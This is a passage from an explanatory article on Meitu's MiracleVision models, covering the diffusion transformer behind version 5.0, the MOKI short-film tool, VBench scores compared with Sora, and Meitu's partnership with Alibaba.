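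Two weeks later, the technology publication GeekPark put MiracleVision on a list of pioneering uses of large models, together with Ant Group, DingTalk and Zhihu. According to Meitu (2023), GeekPark considered productivity, the business model and commercial value. It reasoned that Meitu had shown people would pay for AI features. Meitu's fast-growing subscriptions support that reasoning, but it is not evidence that MiracleVision produces better images than its competitors.

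According to Meitu (2023), Design Room came first in two of three categories, cosmetics and home goods, in a November 2023 contest in which 63 companies competed to make product images with AI. The contest, run by the shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall, was closer to an independent trial and is better evidence than the awards, because entrants had to do a specific job that online shops need. It is still weak evidence about version 4.0, which was not yet out. Design Room combines several tools, so its success cannot be credited to MiracleVision alone. Searches found no outside test of version 4.0's design or video functions.

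### The Meitu–Zcool survey

The *2023 Annual Report on AI Design Practices*, which Meitu and Zcool presented at the conference, found that about 30% of respondents had stopped using AI design tools because of cost, difficulty of use or poor results. Only 8% of companies had adopted them, and internet companies were the most enthusiastic. Foreign tools led in China, although the report described domestic ones as easier to use, with support for Chinese and results suited to Asian aesthetics.

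Meitu's summary omits the sample size and how the organizers chose respondents, so the percentages are rough at best. If the organizers recruited respondents through Zcool's community, designers interested in new tools may be overrepresented. Still, Meitu had little reason to exaggerate how many people give up on AI tools or prefer foreign ones, so those findings are more believable than the praise for domestic products.

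The report also predicted that Chinese tools would overtake foreign ones in China by the end of 2024. Both organizers stood to benefit from this forecast, and Zcool became part of Meitu in February 2024. Searches found no usage figures showing whether the forecast came true. TechNode reported 564 million registered users of approved Chinese AI services in August 2024, but that total includes chatbot users and does not count designers separately. Meitu's *2025 ZCOOL Design Week* (2025) describes AI as part of most designers' workflows but does not compare Chinese and foreign tools. Anyone counting users would also have to decide how to classify a Chinese website that runs on Stable Diffusion.

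## Version 5.0, June 2024: a new architecture, short films and an outside test

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of high-definition video from a prompt. The industry average at the time was about four seconds, according to the Communication University of China. Chinese competitors followed within months, including Vidu in April and Kling, from the short-video company Kuaishou, in June. Meitu had introduced version 4.0, with its motion module, only ten weeks before Sora appeared.

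Wu responded on 17 April at an industry conference on AI-generated content. He showed a 60-second film that Meitu had made with WHEE, Wink and Kaipai, an app for videos of people talking to the camera. The film was as long as Sora's longest clips, but Sora could generate a minute of video in one go. Meitu had scripted, generated and edited its film in separate tools, and the film probably consisted of many short clips.

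The film fitted Wu's argument, which the financial news service Gelonghui reported. He named three conditions for competing in video. First, a model should produce pictures that a camera cannot, complementing filming as a kind of special effect. Second, it should be part of a workflow with other AI functions and ordinary video software, because generated video has few uses on its own. Third, its results should be usable in particular industries, such as e-commerce, advertising and games. Two of the three concern products more than models, which suited a company with many apps and less computing power than OpenAI. Wu added that Meitu was moving its video model from "1.0 to 2.0", a numbering separate from MiracleVision's, and would show the new version in June.

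Meitu released version 5.0 on 12 June 2024 at its third Image Festival. The model now covered audio and text as well as images and video. Meitu claimed improvements in prompt understanding, image stability, motion continuity, subject consistency, control over content, and generation time. It attributed them to a "proprietary" diffusion transformer (DiT) and more parameters, but gave no measurements of the improvements.

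### How a diffusion transformer works

The basic design came from Peebles and Xie (2022), whose *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* described it in detail eighteen months before version 5.0. They also put their code online. Peebles later worked on Sora, which uses the same type of network. "Proprietary" can therefore only mean that Meitu built its own variant, as many developers did.

A diffusion transformer uses a transformer instead of a U-Net to predict the noise, and the rest of the process can stay the same. For a picture of 256×256 pixels, the latent has 32×32 positions with four numbers each. The network cuts the latent into patches of 2×2 positions, which gives 256 patches of 16 numbers. It converts each patch into a longer list of numbers (1,152 in Peebles and Xie's largest model) and adds a code for the patch's place in the picture. It then processes the patches much as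 a language model processes the words of a sentence.

The list of patches passes through a stack of identical blocks, 28 in the largest model. In each block, an attention layer compares every patch with every other and mixes information between them, and a small network then processes each patch separately. The blocks also receive the noise level and a description of what to draw. Peebles and Xie used category labels as the description, while a text-to-image model uses the prompt. A final layer turns each processed patch into a 2×2 patch of predicted noise, and the program puts the patches back in their places.

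Unlike a U-Net, the transformer can relate any two parts of the picture in its first block, and developers can enlarge it simply by adding blocks, lengthening the lists or cutting smaller patches. For a latent I positions wide and patches p positions wide, the number of patches is

T = (I / p)²

so halving p gives four times as many. In the largest model, going from p = 4 to p = 2 raised the computation per round from 29.1 to 118.6 billion operations. Peebles and Xie trained twelve models of different sizes and found that those using more computation consistently produced pictures statistically closer to real ones. The best of them outperformed all earlier diffusion models on a standard test with 256×256 pictures.

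These results also show why Meitu's claim of "more parameters" is weak, since using smaller patches improved the pictures with almost no change in the parameter count.

### Why it suits video

For video, the patches extend through time as well as space. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) explains that Sora first compresses a clip in both space and time, then cuts it into "spacetime patches". A still picture is a clip with one frame, so the same network can learn from both. OpenAI also trained Sora on videos in their original shapes. A comparison model trained only on square crops sometimes produced videos with the subject partly outside the frame.

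The 16-frame clip from the discussion of motion modules has 65,536 positions, so a network that compared each one with every other would need about 4.3 billion comparisons. Grouping the positions into 2×2 patches leaves 16,384 patches and 268 million comparisons. If the compression also merges every four frames into one, there are only 4,096 patches and 17 million comparisons. The network can then directly relate a moving object's positions in different frames, which AnimateDiff's motion module could not do.

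A U-Net with added time layers has to process each frame in full, so the computation grows with every frame. *Snap Video* (Menapace, Siarohin and colleagues, 2024) argued that handling space and time in separate layers also tends to produce "dynamic images", pictures that move a little, instead of coherent action. The paper's transformer trained 3.31 times faster than a U-Net and generated video 4.49 times faster. But it first condenses the patches into a smaller set of tokens, which Peebles and Xie's design does not do, so these figures can't be applied directly to version 5.0.

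Meitu's switch to transformers in June 2024 was early for a company of its size, but it followed a wider move in the field. *StreamDiT* (2025) traces that move from U-Nets with time layers to transformers, including Movie Gen, which had 30 billion parameters and made clips of up to 16 seconds. *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as a dominant model family.

Long videos still required a lot of computation with the new architecture, because doubling the frames doubles the patches and quadruples the comparisons between them. According to slides for *Mask²DiT*, a research project presented in 2025, the leading models of the time, including Kling and the public version of Sora, made single scenes of five to ten seconds.

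### MOKI and the problem of control

Meitu announced MOKI, a tool for making short films rather than short clips, together with version 5.0. The company had found in practice that models like Sora made it hard to tell a coherent story and gave creators little control. OpenAI itself acknowledged that Sora's long clips could become incoherent, that objects could appear from nowhere, and that a bite did not always leave a mark on the food.

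A MOKI user first settles the script, visual style and characters. The program generates a storyboard, a series of still pictures showing the planned shots, and turns the pictures into video clips. It then edits the clips together and adds music, sound effects and subtitles. Meitu intended the tool for animated shorts, short dramas, storybooks and music videos.

Working shot by shot lets a creator find mistakes while they are still easy to correct. Suppose a one-minute film has twelve five-second shots, and the heroine's coat is the wrong color in the seventh. The creator can correct the storyboard picture before animating it or, at worst, generate those five seconds again. If the whole minute came from a single prompt, a new attempt might fix the coat but change everything else. Meitu said that MOKI gave creators more control over both content and costs.

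However, the heroine has to look the same in twelve separately generated clips. Fixing her appearance at the start should help, but Meitu did not explain how MOKI applies it to each shot or how often this succeeds. The problem was far from solved elsewhere. *Mask2DiT* (Qi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) still described video with several scenes as relatively underexplored.

### How the Chinese press received it

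Yicai Global's *Over 80% of Chinese Photo-Editing Site Meitu's Products Use AI, CEO Says* reported that Wu thought it would be hard to catch up with Sora in the short term. He said Meitu's main business was earning money from applications, and he put their market at ten times that of models. The article described MOKI as "based on a large language model", which is misleading. A language model may well write the scripts, but Meitu says MiracleVision supplies the AI models for all the company's products.

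OpenAI's later experience gives Wu's caution some support. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributes the decision to operating costs, competition and changed priorities. But Sora was by then an app as well as a model, so its closure is better evidence that generating video is expensive than that selling applications is an advantage.

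In October 2024, the technology site TechNode published a hands-on article, originally in Chinese, about MOKI. Lee (2024) found the interface intuitive and wrote that making a one- to two-minute film required no professional expertise. He also mentioned a large library of templates and thorough tutorials. The article is better evidence than a rewritten announcement because a journalist had used the product, but ease of use depends at least as much on MOKI's design as on the model behind it.

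### The VBench result

The first outside measurement of a MiracleVision model came seven months after the release. VBench, a public benchmark maintained by researchers at Nanyang Technological University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, has an entry for MiracleVision V5 dated 21 January 2025. The model scored 85.23% overall, compared with 84.28% for Sora.

VBench gives every model the same prompts, roughly 70 to 100 for each of 16 dimensions and usually with five clips per prompt, and programs score the results. Seven dimensions form a quality score, for how good the video looks regardless of the prompt. The other nine form a semantic score, for how well it matches the prompt. AISBench's *VBench 1.0*, the documentation for another implementation of the test, gives the formula for the total:

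total = (4 × quality + semantic) ÷ 5

For V5, this is (4 × 86.68 + 79.43) ÷ 5 = 85.23.

| Score (%) | MiracleVision V5 | Sora |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 85.23 | 84.28 |
| Quality | 86.68 | 85.51 |
| Semantic | 79.43 | 79.35 |
| Dynamic degree | 93.52 | 79.91 |
| Aesthetic quality | 65.28 | 63.46 |
| Imaging quality | 65.67 | 68.28 |
| Multiple objects | 81.60 | 70.85 |
| Color | 89.92 | 80.11 |
| Scene | 46.80 | 56.95 |

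V5 was clearly better at including several requested objects and giving them the right colors, but worse at showing the requested setting. It also scored lower on imaging quality, which measures technical flaws in the frames, such as blur or noise.

Most of V5's 0.95-point lead comes from dynamic degree, which measures whether clips contain large movements. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes this dimension because a completely still video would do well on the other measures of quality over time. It counts half as much as the other quality dimensions, so the quality weights add up to 6.5. V5's 13.61-point advantage in dynamic degree therefore adds 13.61 × 0.5 ÷ 6.5 × 0.8 = 0.84 points to its overall lead.

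Video with more movement can still be worse overall. HiGen, an older research model, scored 99.17 on dynamic degree but only 77.34 in total, partly because its subjects changed more from frame to frame. V5 avoided this problem, scoring 97.32 for subject consistency, slightly above Sora's 96.23. That fits Meitu's claims about continuity and consistency. However, version 4.0 has no known score, so we can't tell from this result how much the new architecture improved on the old one.

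Aesthetic quality matters here because Meitu promotes MiracleVision for its sense of beauty. V5 beat Sora on this measure, but EasyAnimate V5.1, an open-source model listed one day later, scored 69.48. Even AnimateDiff's second version, which used the older motion-module method, reached 67.16. VBench measures aesthetic quality with LAION's scorer, which reflects the taste of a narrow group, so a model tuned to Meitu's users could lose points. The result therefore does not support Meitu's claim to a special strength, though it is also poor evidence that V5 makes ugly videos.

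V5's total score was higher than that of any earlier-dated entry the VBench team had evaluated. By July 2026 it had dropped to seventh, behind six models with later dates. This was a strong result for a company that had said it could not match Sora in the short term. However, VBench tested the public version of Sora, which may have differed from the model OpenAI demonstrated in February 2024.

### Who made the test videos

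An "MVV Team" supplied V5's videos, and the entry has VBench's "silver" certification. Sora's entry is "gold" because the VBench team generated its videos itself. Officially, silver means that a partner team supplied the videos, and bronze means that the model's own developers did. But many silver entries list the developers, such as "Apple Team" for Apple's model and "Wan Team" for Alibaba's Wan2.1. The MVV Team was therefore most likely Meitu's own. VBench does not explain the name, but the letters may stand for "MiracleVision Video".

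This matters because whoever generates the videos chooses the settings. The smallest version of Wan2.1 appears twice in the table. It scored 84.26 with videos from Alibaba's team and 83.31 with videos from the VBench team, a difference of 0.95 points, equal to V5's lead over Sora. Its dynamic degree was 85.56 with Alibaba's videos and 65.19 with the VBench team's. Rewriting the prompts can have a similar effect. Wan2.2 scored 84.23 with prompts improved by a language model and 82.61 with the original prompts.

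None of this suggests that Meitu cheated, and the VBench team scored V5's videos. But a lead of less than one point over Sora is too small to establish which model was better. Meitu may also have improved version 5.0 between June 2024 and January 2025, so the score may not apply to the model it first released.

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first VBench as mainly measuring "superficial faithfulness", meaning whether a video looks convincing, and introduces a new version designed to test things such as physics and common sense. The original 16 dimensions don't include either the control or the storytelling that Meitu promised with MOKI.

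### Alibaba's models and version 6

Wan2.1 scored 84.70 in January 2025, just behind V5. Five weeks later, a newer build scored 86.22. In September, Meitu began working with Wan2.1's developer, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, whose models are called Tongyi Wanxiang in Chinese. Under the partnership, Meitu uses these models in its apps, mainly for video features such as "AI Animation" and "Creative Effects" (Meitu, 2025).

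Meitu said in the announcement that it would use Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang to improve the training of its own specialized models. It did not say how, but it could fine-tune Alibaba's weights, some of which are public, or train its models on videos that Alibaba's had generated. Either way, "self-developed" can no longer mean that Meitu built everything from the ground up, at least for video after September 2025. The partnership does not show how Meitu built version 5.0 a year earlier.

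MiracleVision V6 followed on 17 June 2026. It has a mixture-of-experts architecture, which divides the network into many specialized parts and uses only a few for each input, so a developer can add parameters without a matching increase in computation. Meitu says V6 accepts text, images, video and audio, and can break a visual task down into steps.

On the same occasion, Meitu said that MiracleVision had handled an average of 96.3% of calls to the generative AI features in its photo and video products from January to May 2026. 北京商报 credited this to V6, but V6 did not come out until June, so the figure must refer mostly to earlier versions. If the count is right, it is strong evidence that Meitu still relies on models under its own name, but weaker evidence that it is independent of Alibaba, because Meitu did not say whether it counts a MiracleVision model fine-tuned from outside weights as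 its own. The number of calls is also a crude measure, since a quick photo effect may count the same as a video that costs far more to generate.

Liu Luoqi, the head of MT Lab, told 申思琦 that Meitu uses its own models where a product needs deep customization and may use other companies' models for more standard tasks. Chief product officer Chen Jianyi said that Meitu can try a new idea with an outside model and invest in its own once customers have shown they will pay. Under that policy, outside models would mostly handle new or minor features, which would help explain their small share of calls.
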